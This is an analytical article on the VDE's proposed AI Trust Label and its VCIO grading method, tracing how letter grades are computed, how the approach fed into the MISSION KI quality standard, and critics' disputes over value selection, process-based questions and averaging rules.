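# Criticism and reception of the VDE's values-based AI trust label

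## How the VDE label grades an AI product

The AI Trust Label is a proposed label for products that contain artificial intelligence. It gives a product five grades from A (best) to G (worst), one each for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The VDE, a German engineering association, published the grading method in April 2022. In *Trust in AI* (Strehlitz, 2022), the project's leader, Sebastian Hallensleben, says the idea came from the energy label on household appliances. Later standards have borrowed the method, and critics have found fault with it. Both the borrowing and the criticism depend a good deal on which questions someone must answer about a product and what arithmetic turns the answers into grades.

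### A hundred guidelines and no way to check them

The VDE (Verband der Elektrotechnik Elektronik Informationstechnik) had 36,000 members in 2020. It tests products and represents Germany in several bodies that write European and international technical standards. The VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that works as a think tank, led a consortium called the AI Ethics Impact Group. The other members came from the think tank iRights.Lab and from universities and research institutes in Kaiserslautern, Darmstadt, Stuttgart, Tübingen and Karlsruhe, and none came from a company that sells AI.

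The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (April 2020) starts from the fact that "well over a hundred" sets of AI ethics guidelines already existed, nearly all of which named the same few values. It remained unclear what an organisation had to do to honour those values, and an oversight body can hardly enforce a principle it cannot measure. The group wrote that everyone agrees algorithms should not discriminate, but people disagree about what discrimination is and how to check for it.

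The group proposed a method, VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables), for describing products independently of where people use them. Software that estimates whether a convicted criminal will reoffend would get the same grades in a parole hearing as in planning for life after release. The group treated the choice of which grades a use requires as a separate decision and offered a risk matrix for it that sorts uses of AI by their potential for harm. The 2022 specification contains only the method for describing products and sets no minimum grades. In the lecture slides *Operationalising Trust*, Hallensleben (2023) called the acceptable level "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction".

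### From a value to an answer

Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) turned the idea into usable tables in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, which the VDE issued as VDE SPEC 90012.

The tables have four levels. A value is a general concern that should guide action. It is too abstract to check, so each value has criteria, which define when a product fulfils or violates it. Criteria are usually not directly observable either, so each criterion has indicators, which are written as questions. The observables are the possible answers to each question, and each answer has its letter.

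The first criterion for transparency, for example, is T1, the documentation of data sets, and its first indicator, T1.1, is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" For an A, the producer needs structured datasheets (standard forms that describe a data set) with detailed information on how the data were handled, who collected them and by what method. For a G, the answer is no. The three answers in between are datasheets with gaps, patchy information without datasheets, and only a general note on where the data came from. Because there are only five possible answers, two of the seven letters go unused.

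The specification has 53 questions under 15 criteria, and the number of possible grades varies by question. P1.1, on whether the organisation complies with the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), allows only A or G. F3.1, on renewable energy in the data centres where the developers built the system, uses all seven letters, from G for under 20% to A for at least 99% plus a climate-positive data centre.

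| Value | Criteria | Number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation of data sets; documentation of the system's operation; intelligibility; accessibility | 12 |
| Accountability | Processes in the life cycle; corporate or institutional liability; human oversight | 11 |
| Privacy | Process for handling data; protection of personal data; consent, information and influence | 8 |
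| Fairness | Fairness during development; working and supply chain conditions; ecological sustainability | 12 |
| Reliability | Robustness by design; robustness in operation | 10 |

None of these criteria and questions follows logically from the value above it. The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledged that somebody has to choose at every level, and that each choice is partly a value judgement. The group borrowed an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, one of its members, whose earlier work is the foundation of VCIO. In his example, the value is the water quality of a lake, and people who drink from the lake choose different criteria from people who fish in it. Both groups would look at the phosphate level, but a low level is better for drinking water than for fish.

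### From answers to grades

The aggregation rule combines up to 53 letter grades into five. Hauschke and Hildebrandt marked nine questions that can be skipped before this step, including all five on human oversight, because which of those five apply depends on whether a person makes the final decision, can step into every decision cycle, or monitors the system from outside. If a product contains several data sets or models that would earn different answers to the same question, the worst answer counts.

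The assessor then works through each criterion in three steps:

1. **Negative anchor.** An anchor indicator can settle a criterion alone. If a negative anchor gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation stops there. At F or better, the anchor counts like any ordinary indicator.
2. **Positive anchor.** If a positive anchor gets an A, the criterion gets an A. At B or worse, it too counts like any ordinary indicator.
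3. **Rounded average.** Each letter becomes a penalty score, from 0 for A through 1 for B and so on to 6 for G. The assessor adds the scores, divides by the number of indicators that apply, rounds to a whole number and translates the result back into a letter.

The specification gives an example with two indicators, one graded A (0) and the other B (1). Their average, 0.5, rounds up to 1, which is a B, so a tie between two neighbouring letters goes to the worse one. The same calculation applies to T1, the documentation of data sets, which also has two indicators. A product with full datasheets (A on T1.1) and a slightly incomplete account of what the data are like (B on T1.2) gets a B on T1.

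The assessor then averages the criterion scores to grade each value, this time without anchors. Suppose the same product has an A, a D and a C on the other three transparency criteria. Its scores are 1, 0, 3 and 2, which average 1.5, and the label shows a C for transparency. Every criterion has the same weight, however many questions it has. The single question on GDPR compliance therefore makes up a third of the privacy grade, as much as the three questions on protecting personal data combined.

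Only one of the 53 indicators in the published tables is marked as an anchor. This is P2.1, on how anonymous the data are, and it is a positive anchor. A producer who can justify the claim that a data set contains no personal data gets an A for the whole criterion, whatever the answers on data extraction and attacks. This is reasonable enough, since there would be no personal data to extract. No indicator is marked as a negative anchor, so the first step has no effect.

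This seems inconsistent with how the VDE has presented the method. In his slides, Hallensleben used the question about the data's origin as the example of a negative anchor, a minimum that a product has to meet before the later questions on its data can count. In the 2022 table, that question is an ordinary indicator. A product with no record of where its data came from, but a full analysis of their characteristics, would score 6 and 0 and get a D for that criterion, whereas with a negative anchor it would get a G.

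### What changed between 2020 and 2022

The AI Ethics Label, which the consortium proposed in 2020, had six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The group drew them from a comparison of existing guidelines. In the tally Hallensleben showed, which covered 21 documents, privacy, accountability and fairness came up 17 times each, and transparency, safety and the common good (which included sustainability) came up 15 times each. Human oversight came next with 12. It got no grade of its own on either label, though in 2022 it became a criterion under accountability.

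VDE SPEC 90012 has five values, with justice renamed fairness and environmental sustainability moved under it as criterion F3. The AI Ethics Impact Group had deliberately chosen the word "justice" because it thought "fairness" mostly refers to an algorithm's output, and it also wanted to cover the hidden, badly paid work of people who label training data. The 2022 tables still include a question about those workers. Fairness, the narrower term, now covers a wider range of issues, from biased data to working conditions to electronic waste. A product with an A for fairness in development, an A for working conditions and a G for ecology would get a C for fairness, and a buyer could not tell from that letter that the problem was electricity use and electronic waste.

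The vocabulary also shifted from ethics to trust. In 2020 a value was a "general ethical concern". Hauschke and Hildebrandt reproduced that passage in quotation marks but with "trustworthiness" in place of "ethical", and the label's name changed in a similar way. The consortium had suggested five to seven grades, and the specification has seven. The consortium had produced sample tables for only three values and warned that they lacked the detail for direct use, whereas the 2022 tables cover all five. The averaging was also new, since the consortium had recommended minimum requirements instead.

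### Who wrote the specification

Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum started the project. Hallensleben led it for the VDE, and both authors, Andreas Hauschke and Stefanie Hildebrandt, also worked there. Hauschke and Hildebrandt also list 17 experts in the project group.

Ten of the 17 people came from companies: four from the chemicals maker BASF, three from Siemens, two from the software firm SAP and one from TÜV Süd, which tests and certifies products. Four came from universities: two from Tübingen, one from the Technical University of Darmstadt and one from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Two came from iRights.Lab, one from the Steinbeis Institut and none from a consumer organisation.

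Five of the experts (Paul Grünke, Thilo Hagendorff, Christoph Hubig, Wulf Loh and Michael Puntschuh) had also co-authored the consortium's 2020 report, as had Hallensleben and Hauschke. The Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Kaiserslautern laboratory that had supplied the risk matrix are absent from the 2022 list. Papers on VCIO from Karlsruhe, Tübingen or Darmstadt may therefore be critical, but they come from institutions that helped develop the method.

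A VDE SPEC also goes through a less demanding procedure than a full standard. The procedure does not require all potential stakeholders to take part, and the VDE published no draft of this one before the final text.

### The label in use

In slides from July 2023, Hallensleben described how a product would get the label. The company would join the AI Trust Alliance, a body the slides described as "under construction", sign a licence agreement and register the product. It would then either grade the product itself or pay an approved certification institution to audit it. After that it could use the label, and the product would go into a database.

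Other documents from those years also describe the label as forthcoming. The VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) announced a partnership with the French research consortium Confiance.ai, with a combined Franco-German version due by 2023. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024), the standards arm of a worldwide engineers' organisation, presented a joint specification that draws on VDE SPEC 90012, but still referred to the "upcoming label" and invited others to help develop it. The OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label*, an entry in an international catalogue of AI tools, lists no use cases. The VDE's current page about trustworthy AI presents the specification, a separate quality seal called AIQ, and the MISSION KI quality standard for low-risk AI, which the VDE (2025) helped to develop, but names no product with the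 AI Trust Label.

No product that carries the VDE's AI Trust Label turned up in the sources consulted. Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), a review from an EU-funded project, put the label on a shortlist that was supposed to include only schemes that had been evaluated or already used. This is thin evidence of use, because the same shortlist includes a mandatory labelling scheme that a German government commission had only recommended, and the review lists six values for the VDE's label, the number from 2020.

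## The case for the approach and its use in later standards

The label's designers argue for it largely by elimination. Hallensleben and Andreas Kaminski, who led the philosophy department at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) and belonged to the AI Ethics Impact Group, compare the same three ways of bringing ethics into AI. Developers could build ethical rules into the system, companies could leave ethical decisions to a procedure such as an ethics board, or a standard could describe the product. They reject the first two.

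### Rules, boards or a description

Hallensleben gives two examples of fixed rules: a child matters more than an old person, and a hundred severe injuries are better than one death. Many people would object to a car that followed either. In HLRS's *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaminski argued that nobody could write rules acceptable internationally and in every use of AI. In an article from the University of Stuttgart, he added that explicit rules leave out the implicit ones. Traffic regulations, for example, do not specify how to merge in heavy traffic, but drivers still have to do it.

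Kaminski expected advisory boards inside companies to quickly become "pro forma and ineffective". He also thought relying on procedures invites people to exploit grey areas and often leaves it unclear who makes the final decision. He named no board that had failed in this way.

A standard description needs less agreement than a rule does. Two governments can accept that a product has an A for privacy and a D for transparency, and still disagree about whether a D is good enough for a hospital. Kaminski claimed that the 2020 proposal works in societies with different values, always evaluates an application in its specific context, and lets people see how the evaluation came about. The claim about context depends on the risk matrix, which is not part of VDE SPEC 90012, so it does not hold for the label alone.

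Hallensleben's slides also list benefits for companies and governments. Good products would stand out in the market, competition would be fairer, and policymakers could limit bureaucracy. Kaminski thought companies would also have a reason to improve their algorithms, because buyers could look up the details behind the letter ratings. Nobody can check these effects until products carry the label.

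The argument for a description over fixed rules seems sound to me in outline, but the argument against procedures is weaker.

The VDE's accountability questions cover a company's processes and liability arrangements, so the grades rely partly on the kind of procedure that Kaminski distrusted. Hallensleben defines standardisation as building consensus "among all relevant stakeholders" and then writing it down in a form that is useful in practice. VDE SPEC 90012 does not meet the first half of that definition, because its expert group included no consumer organisation.

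### Praise from researchers

The warmest praise comes from Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand in Karlsruhe, whose *Implementing AI ethics* (2025) calls VCIO "highly applicable and easy to understand" and a practicable way to compare and measure ethical aspects of AI systems. They think the question format, with up to seven possible answers, allows an evaluation that is detailed and still easy to trace. However, Rafaela Hillerbrand was assessing a method she had helped to propose as a co-author of the 2020 report.

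The three researchers also tried the approach on a robot that searches for radiological hazards and on a system that swaps faces for entertainment. These case studies are evidence that people can apply the general structure to very different products. They are weaker evidence about the VDE's 53 questions, because the researchers used their own extended version, VPCIO, and changed many of the values, criteria and questions. The researchers also expect any such list to need changes for each context.

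Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024) were outside the consortium, at universities in Germany, Brazil and the United States. In *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, they call VCIO "a valid contribution to the field". In the same sentence they turn to its limitations, which are the unclear source of its values and the lack of a required minimum.

The praise is brief and comes from a literature review that leads up to a competing framework, so Corrêa and colleagues had a reason to look for gaps. Still, they criticized a comparable guidebook from Google for giving developers no standard for judging their progress, and they did not criticize VCIO for this. They also describe a framework by Ciobanu and Mesnita for ethical AI in industry, in which a developer or consumer uses VCIO to define the relevant principles. Outsiders thus seem to have reused VCIO,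 though only in theory, and Corrêa and colleagues found it unclear how the rest of that framework would work in practice.

### The MISSION KI quality standard

The most substantial reuse of the VDE's approach is in a voluntary German standard for low-risk AI. The standard was developed under MISSION KI, a federal initiative that the engineering academy acatech ran from May 2023 to December 2025 with money from Germany's digital ministry. When MISSION KI (2023) announced the consortium that would develop the standard, it planned to base a voluntary German AI quality seal on it. The partners presented the finished standard in Berlin in November 2025.

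VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) names five partners: the VDE itself, the consultancy PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* adds a sixth, CertifAI. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) also contributed quality criteria and testing procedures, according to its *Mission KI Innovation- and Quality Center (IQZ) Kaiserslautern*.

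The consortium wrote the standard mainly for start-ups and for small and medium-sized companies whose products fall below the high-risk threshold of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The law currently requires little of such products beyond some transparency. The VDE first had a different market in mind, since Hauschke and Hildebrandt wrote their specification for products that need "a particularly demanding level of trust".

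| | VDE SPEC 90012 (2022) | MISSION KI quality standard (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Transparency; accountability; privacy; fairness; reliability | Transparency; human oversight and control; data quality, protection and management; non-discrimination; reliability; AI-specific cybersecurity |
| Grades | A to G | A to D |
| Minimum grade | None | Depends on the product's use |
| Result | One letter per value | Pass or fail, with a report |

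The values come from the seven requirements in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The German standard's six values do not include two of those requirements, accountability and societal and environmental well-being. Human oversight is now a value in its own right. The VDE's questions on working conditions and ecology have no counterpart among the new standard's 15 criteria.

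For the detailed test criteria, the consortium drew on VDE SPEC 90012, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and AIC4, a catalogue for AI cloud services from the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. The Fraunhofer guideline covers risks, criteria and countermeasures in more than 160 pages. The consortium arranged the combined material from these three catalogues in the four levels of VCIO.

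OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in the international catalogue that also lists the VDE's label, explains the full procedure. A company first describes the product's purpose, components and surroundings. It then carries out a protection needs analysis to determine how much each requirement matters for this use, usually rating the need as high, moderate or low.

Reliability always applies, but the company can drop other values, in whole or in part, under conditions the standard defines. For software that optimises power distribution, non-discrimination matters little because the decisions depend on technical parameters. Transparency matters a lot because operators and authorities must be able to check why power went where it did.

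The company then grades the product from A to D, where D means it does not meet the requirement, and backs the grades with documents and technical tests. The combined grade for each criterion must reach the minimum set by the protection need. If the need is high, the product must get an A on that criterion, even if all its other grades are excellent.

This fills the gap the VDE left when it published grades without minimum levels. Like the 2020 risk matrix, the protection needs analysis connects a product's description to its use. But a pass means only that the company's measures look appropriate for one particular use, and the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. Two products that pass may have quite different grades, so a buyer needs the reports to compare them.

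The result also applies to only one version of the system. It becomes invalid if the system's purpose changes, outside conditions change materially, or the developers modify the system significantly. An outside check is optional.

The consortium also built an open-source testing portal that guides companies through the assessment, stores their documentation and gives access to technical testing tools. The VDE expects start-ups to use the resulting report with investors and in public tenders, where it would give purchasers common criteria for comparing AI products.

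There is still little evidence that companies use the standard. The OECD's entry lists no use cases, and the VDE's announcement names no company that had tried it. By February 2026 the VDE was selling help with assessments. Its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a kick-off workshop, support throughout the assessment and a jointly written report at the end, but names no customers and reports no results. It is unclear how many companies have bought an assessment.

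The standard shows that VCIO can serve as the structure for a longer and more practical test. Fraunhofer IAIS's participation also lends the approach some support, since the institute had a large catalogue of its own. But the choice of VCIO was partly the VDE's own. The VDE helped to write the standard and now earns money from it, and it also presents the AI Quality & Testing Hub's services as one of its building blocks for trust in AI.

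TÜV SÜD, which had an expert in the 2022 project group, has launched a separate test mark for low-risk AI. The mark competes with the MISSION KI standard, which used the group's work as one of its sources. According to Quality Digest, the mark's first areas of application are algorithms for automatic sliding doors and autonomous vehicles that move goods within a site.

### Listings, citations and European standards

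The OECD's listings of these projects make them easier to find but are not evidence of official approval or quality. Its catalogue entry for the 2020 report, OECD's *An interdisciplinary framework to operationalise AI ethics*, has no use cases, and the AI Ethics Impact Group wrote the description itself ("We have prepared this report"). The OECD states in a disclaimer that it neither vets nor endorses the tools in the catalogue. OECD's *MISSION KI* (2025), an entry in a separate database of government policies, came from a national contact point and classes the initiative as non-binding.

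DIN and DKE's *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), the second edition of a German national plan for AI standards, also has close ties to the VDE. DIN is Germany's national standards institute, DKE is a joint body of DIN and the VDE, and the VDE had a place in the roadmap's steering group. More than 570 experts contributed to the roadmap. One of its six main recommendations is a general programme for assessing and certifying trustworthy AI systems. A method like VCIO could supply part of such a programme, but the recommendation does not name a method.

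*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, is a more critical reading that came out of discussions following the roadmap. It compares what transparency means in seven documents, including VDE SPEC 90012, the AI Act and the Fraunhofer guideline. The researchers used 24 criteria, such as whether a document covers training data or treats users as an audience. At least two of them read each document, and the wider group settled disagreements.

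Of the seven documents, only the VDE's specification and the AI Act specifically addressed transparency towards regulators and public authorities. But Genovesi and colleagues found the definition of transparency unclear or missing in the VDE's specification, as it was in the Fraunhofer guideline and an OECD framework. The VDE's specification was also the only one that did not treat a system's intended purpose as something to disclose. That omission fits the VDE's decision to describe products independently of their use, but a buyer would presumably want to know what a system is for.

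None of the seven researchers listed the VDE as an employer, so their findings are more independent of it than the MISSION KI standard is. The findings are also not an endorsement, because the researchers chose the specification after it had come up in the roadmap discussions, and they found that no two of the seven documents contained fully compatible ideas of transparency.

Adoption in a European standard would matter more than any of this, because the AI Act relies on such standards to turn its general requirements into technical ones. The consortium sought to influence EU policy from the start. It timed its 2020 report for the consultation on the European Commission's white paper on AI, and Hallensleben said the group had already been talking to the Commission's key AI staff for several months. According to the University of Stuttgart's article, the European Parliament and the High-Level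 Expert Group had shown interest, and the German justice and labour ministries had a project to assess how the concept could work in employment and public administration.

By 2023 Hallensleben also chaired JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed a committee draft on "Artificial Intelligence trustworthiness characterisation", which is nearly the title of the VDE specification. The draft may have been an attempt to bring VCIO into European standards, but the site lists only its title.

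The project the committee began in April 2024 has a different name and a broader purpose. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a set of terms, concepts and "high-level horizontal requirements", with a method for adapting them to particular fields, and does not mention VCIO or letter grades. In 2026 DIN still listed the framework's second part, on accuracy and robustness, as a draft.

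## Disputes over measuring and combining values

Few researchers have criticised VCIO by name. Those who have done so dispute the choice of values, what the questions measure, or how the letter grades are combined, and they seldom object to the grading of products itself. Some of the best arguments against the 2022 specification come from the 2020 report that introduced the method.

### Where the values come from

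Corrêa and colleagues object that the VCIO publications leave unclear where the values came from and what parameters governed the meta-analysis of existing publications behind them. They agree that the values are well known in AI ethics, but they consider the missing explanation a weakness in the method. They make similar complaints about frameworks from Microsoft and the British innovation agency Digital Catapult.

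In a footnote on the page that mentions the meta-analysis, the AI Ethics Impact Group refers readers to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) by Thilo Hagendorff, a member of the group. Hagendorff analysed 21 major guidelines, the same number that Hallensleben's later tally covered. The six values match that tally's six most frequent entries if safety counts as reliability and the common good as environmental sustainability.

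The objection still has some merit. reframetech, a Bertelsmann Stiftung project, describes a meta-analysis of more than 100 guidelines, not 21. The group also said it chose the values because they were workable in practice and were basic requirements for preventing harm and serving public welfare, but it did not explain how it weighed these reasons against the counts. Hauschke and Hildebrandt listed five values in 2022 without explaining the selection. A count of guidelines also measures only how popular a value is among people who write guidelines.

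### Values without principles

Martin and colleagues object instead that VCIO has no principles. They define a value as a desirable state, which concerns what is good, and a principle as a norm that guides action, which concerns what is right. The 2020 report has "principles" in its title, but they found that it names none, or at least leaves unclear what the word means there.

Their revision, VPCIO, puts principles between values and criteria. They argue that developers cannot tell what to do from an abstract value, that existing AI ethics guidelines consist mainly of principles, and that many guidelines share the same principles.

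VPCIO's three values are well-being, justice and understanding. The researchers based them on their own comparison of ethics guidelines, international conventions and laws. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability are values in the VDE's tables but principles in VPCIO. Fairness becomes part of justice. One principle can serve two values, as transparency serves justice and understanding.

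One chain in VPCIO runs from the value of well-being to the principle of enhancing autonomy, then to the criterion of enhancing human decision-making, and finally to the question "Does the system encourage the user to make decisions?" To get an A, the system must fully support autonomous decisions. For a reconnaissance robot, this means the operator gets all the relevant information, the system does not push any option, and the operator can choose something else just as easily.

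Much of the revision relabels existing VDE criteria. Martin and colleagues took the criteria for privacy and accountability almost entirely from the VDE's tables, so a product's grades on them would hardly change. Well-being is a more substantial addition, because the VDE's questions are mostly about preventing harm and keeping records, while VPCIO also has criteria for whether a system improves people's decisions, physical abilities or creativity.

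However, if the revision means that each product needs its own version of the questions, as Martin and colleagues expect, buyers can no longer use the letter ratings to compare products, which was the main reason to have a label.

### A choice at every level

The AI Ethics Impact Group had accepted that the choice at every level involves a value judgement, so it would probably have expected others to prefer different values. It added that the choice also depends on what data are available, and used Hubig's term "indicator politics" for this.

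A critic cannot refute the VDE's tables just by showing that they contain value judgements. The important questions are who made those judgements and whether they gave reasons. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that benchmarking ethics is impossible and similarly recommends asking whose values AI research encodes. Its argument concerns AI research in general, not VCIO, but it applies here too. The VDE's 2022 tables explain how to answer each question but rarely why the project group chose it.

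In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022), Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues call the group's approach "deterministic". Their own framework, from Delft University of Technology, also breaks values into criteria. To avoid "a mere checklist", they added discussions among people with different stakes in a system and ways of explaining the system to each of them.

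The word "deterministic" fits the finished label but not the process the group had in mind for writing the tables, which was a long negotiation with all stakeholders. In the finished label, the same answers always produce the same letters, as they must in any label that allows comparison. Yurrita and colleagues also accept that people can use their criteria as a checklist for a finished system. The real difference is that discussion under VCIO can end once the tables are published, while the Delft researchers want it to continue during the assessment of each system.

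### What the questions measure

A harder problem is whether a good grade for fairness means that a product treats people fairly. The table for F1, fairness during development, has seven questions:

| Indicator | What the best answer requires of the developer |
|---|---|
| F1.1 | Consider direct users, others the system affects and the wider social setting |
| F1.2 | Identify all target groups, including those that arise from misuse, and justify the selection |
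| F1.3 | Research marginalised groups and the risks to them, and involve them in development |
| F1.4 | Define fairness together with these groups, commit to the definition and publish it |
| F1.5 | Use several metrics that match the definition, developed with these groups and open to the public |
| F1.6 | Publish an analysis of harmful biases in the data and the measures against them |
| F1.7 | Document trade-offs with these groups and balance them on the basis of their feedback |

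None of these answers requires a particular fairness result. F1.5 is about whether metrics are in place, not what they show. Suppose hiring software rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. The developer could in principle get an A on all seven questions by measuring the gap, discussing it with the women affected and publishing the reasons for leaving it as it is. The A would reflect the developer's diligence, but the questions may still do some good because few companies would want to publish such reasons.

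F3.1, on renewable energy, is the only one of the 53 questions with a numerical threshold. Its answers are percentages, and a developer cannot improve the grade by documenting a low figure well. Even R1.3, on the quality of development, sets no minimum accuracy, though it requires performance metrics and live tests for the best grade.

Some questions in the tables concern the system itself rather than procedure, such as whether anyone can extract personal data from it or whether it can cope with a changing environment. The questions on fairness in development, however, do not cover results.

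The AI Ethics Impact Group warned in 2020 that looking only at processes relies on good intentions and may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. But it also thought processes suit cases where people disagree about what a value requires. It therefore wanted to combine requirements for processes with requirements for the system.

In the group's own sample table, the best answer on bias in training data required the developer to ensure demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity. In a lending system, demographic parity means that the same share of each group gets a loan. Equality of odds means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and that the same holds among people who would not repay.

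Equality of odds usually conflicts with equal approval rates across groups. If *b* is the share of a group that would repay a loan, *t* the approval rate among those people and *f* the approval rate among the rest, the group's overall approval rate is *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*). Equality of odds is satisfied if, for example, *t* is 90% and *f* is 10% in every group. The overall approval rate is then 58% for a group in which 60% would repay and 34% for a group in which 30% would. When groups differ in *b*, their overall rates can be equal only if *t* equals *f*, which means the lender's decisions do not depend on whether people would repay.

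The 2020 answer was too demanding, and it made sense to let developers choose a definition of fairness that suits the product. The VDE could still have asked how closely the product meets that definition, which would have measured a result without imposing one definition on everyone.

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, adapted the four levels of VCIO to test autonomous systems in simulation. Their version is more outcome-based because its observables are records of what the system did. In their military demonstration, a drone searches for targets such as a mobile radar. To pass one sample test, the drone has to detect a vehicle in half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is in view, with a detection confidence above 0.35. The researchers then vary conditions such as rain, fog and altitude, and a pass under harder conditions earns a higher score.

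This is much closer to measuring behaviour than the VDE's fairness questions are. Numbers make the value judgements easier to check, but somebody still has to decide that half of the frames is enough, and users can adjust how much each condition counts. It is also debatable whether spotting a vehicle in fog is an ethical achievement.

### Averages and minimum requirements

The AI Ethics Impact Group considered two ways to combine grades. One was to average them, as schools do when a D on one maths test and a B on another make a C. The other was to set minimum requirements for each overall grade, as in water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is.

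The group recommended minimum requirements. It considered every indicator necessary for an ethical system, so a good grade on one could not make up for a bad grade on another. It gave the example of a developer who checks a system for bias but does nothing about any bias found, which has the same effect as not checking.

The group also admitted that if a product has a B for a value, its maker gains nothing from improving a single indicator, because the letter stays the same. It suggested adding a plus sign to the letter for products with a certain number of better grades.

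Hauschke and Hildebrandt chose rounded averages instead, and they average criteria because all criteria have the same significance. The group had reached the opposite conclusion from nearly the same premise, that all indicators are equally important. Equal importance determines how much weight each grade should get in an average, but leaves open whether one grade can compensate for another. The group argued that it cannot, and the 2022 specification does not address that argument.

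The following table shows that grades under the 2022 rule can differ greatly from grades under the strictest kind of minimum requirement, where the worst criterion determines the grade. The products are invented, and the VDE has not published these examples.

| Value | Criterion grades | Average (2022 rule) | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | G, A, A | C | G |
| Fairness | C, C, C | C | C |
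| Transparency | G, A, A, A | C | G |
| Reliability | G, A | D | G |

In the first row, the penalty scores are 6, 0 and 0, which average 2, or a C. A company gets a G for fairness in development only if it answers "no" to nearly all of the seven questions in F1. Such a company would have no definition of fairness, no metrics and no analysis of its data, but it would still get a C for fairness if its supply chain and electricity were exemplary. A company with middling grades throughout would also get a C. Under the 2022 tables, no single failed criterion can bring an otherwise perfect value below a D.

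If a strict worst-grade rule applied to every indicator, one "no" among twelve fairness questions would give a product a G, and most products might end up at the bottom of the scale. The group's proposal was more flexible, since it would have let stakeholders negotiate the minimum for each letter. Negative anchors could have been a compromise, but the published tables have none, and even if they did, an anchor could make a product fail only the criterion it belonged to.

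Diller and colleagues found a different compromise, which reports two figures. The combined score is the lowest score among the tests passed, and the confidence figure is the share of tests passed. In their example, a drone passes tests worth 30, 80 and 50 points on its first run and gets 30 points at 100% confidence. On the second run it fails the 30-point test, so its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 66%. The confidence figure shows the failure, but anyone who looks only at the score would think the drone had improved.

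### When one failure should sink a value

Martin and colleagues think the right rule depends on the use. They would first let assessors decide which grade counts as a failure. The VDE's rule for negative anchors applies only at grade G, but a D for protection against attacks might be unacceptable for a rescue robot.

In their worked example, such a D makes the whole criterion a D. If the higher levels are then averaged as usual, the principle above the criterion gets a C and the value of well-being gets a B. If the D instead carries upwards, well-being gets a D. The robot's rating for well-being therefore depends on a rule that the buyer never sees.

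Two further cases concern discrimination. In the first, a fictional robot enters an area with a possible radiation hazard to detect people there. It detects people of colour 50% of the time and other people 95% of the time. Martin and colleagues argue that using this robot would be ethically unacceptable, since detection may be a matter of life and death. They want failure on this criterion to lower the overall rating for justice.

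The other case is an app that swaps faces in pictures for private entertainment. It works less well when one face belongs to a person of colour and the other to a white person. The criterion fails here too, but the researchers are more tentative about what should follow. If this failure determined the grade for the whole value, it could lead to advice against buying the app or even a ban. Some people might find that excessive for an app with no significant effects on society, and would instead average the bad grade with the others. The researchers would still want the low grade for non-discrimination to be visible. They also note that the app could do serious harm if someone used it to spread manipulated photos of people without their consent.

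The distinction is plausible, but none of the seven questions under this criterion, which Martin and colleagues took from the VDE's F1 table, requires a detection rate. A developer who carefully measured and published the 50% figure could get good grades on all of them. The robot could therefore still rate well under a stricter aggregation rule unless somebody also added a question about results.

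The other problem is that the same kind of failure would lead to different letters in different products. The 2020 design avoided this by keeping the letters the same for every use and letting regulators set different minimum grades. But a minimum grade does not work well when the grade is an average. A regulator that required at least a C for fairness would accept the company in the table above that had done almost nothing about fairness in development. Setting a minimum grade for each criterion, as the MISSION KI quality standard does, would be safer.

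### Conflicts between values

Values can also conflict, so that no product could get top grades for everything. In Hubig's lake example, the people who drink the water and those who fish in it want different phosphate levels, and both criteria belong to the same value. A single grade for the lake would have to favour one group or hide the disagreement in an average.

Suppose a developer retrains a model several times to make it work equally well for everyone, and uses much more electricity in the process. The VDE's grade for fairness in development might rise by one letter while its grade for ecology falls by one. Because the criteria have equal weight, the average stays the same, which treats the two changes as equally valuable even though nobody has argued that they are.

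When two of the five grades conflict, buyers can still see both letters. Hauschke and Hildebrandt expect them to compare, for example, a product that is better on privacy with one that is better on transparency. The label's tables already reduce this particular conflict, because a company does not have to publish personal data to get the best transparency grade. On access to data sets, the best answer for transparency is to open them to operators, authorities and trusted outsiders such as researchers, possibly under a confidentiality agreement.

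The AI Ethics Impact Group thought that conflicting values had to be ranked for each use. Regulators could rank them in negotiation with the people affected, and users could rank them according to their own preferences. The group described two approaches. One starts with the most urgent problem, the one that would make further action difficult if it remained unsolved. The other gives priority to values that affect what people can do later, including "option values", which concern how many choices remain open, and "legacy values", which concern people's ability to judge their own decisions.

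If more reliability meant less privacy, for instance, the group would consider whether the trade-off left people with more or fewer choices and whether they could still assess its consequences. Reasonable people could discuss these questions and still reach opposite rankings. The group acknowledged that in such conflicts the basic aim of making values measurable "cannot be achieved".

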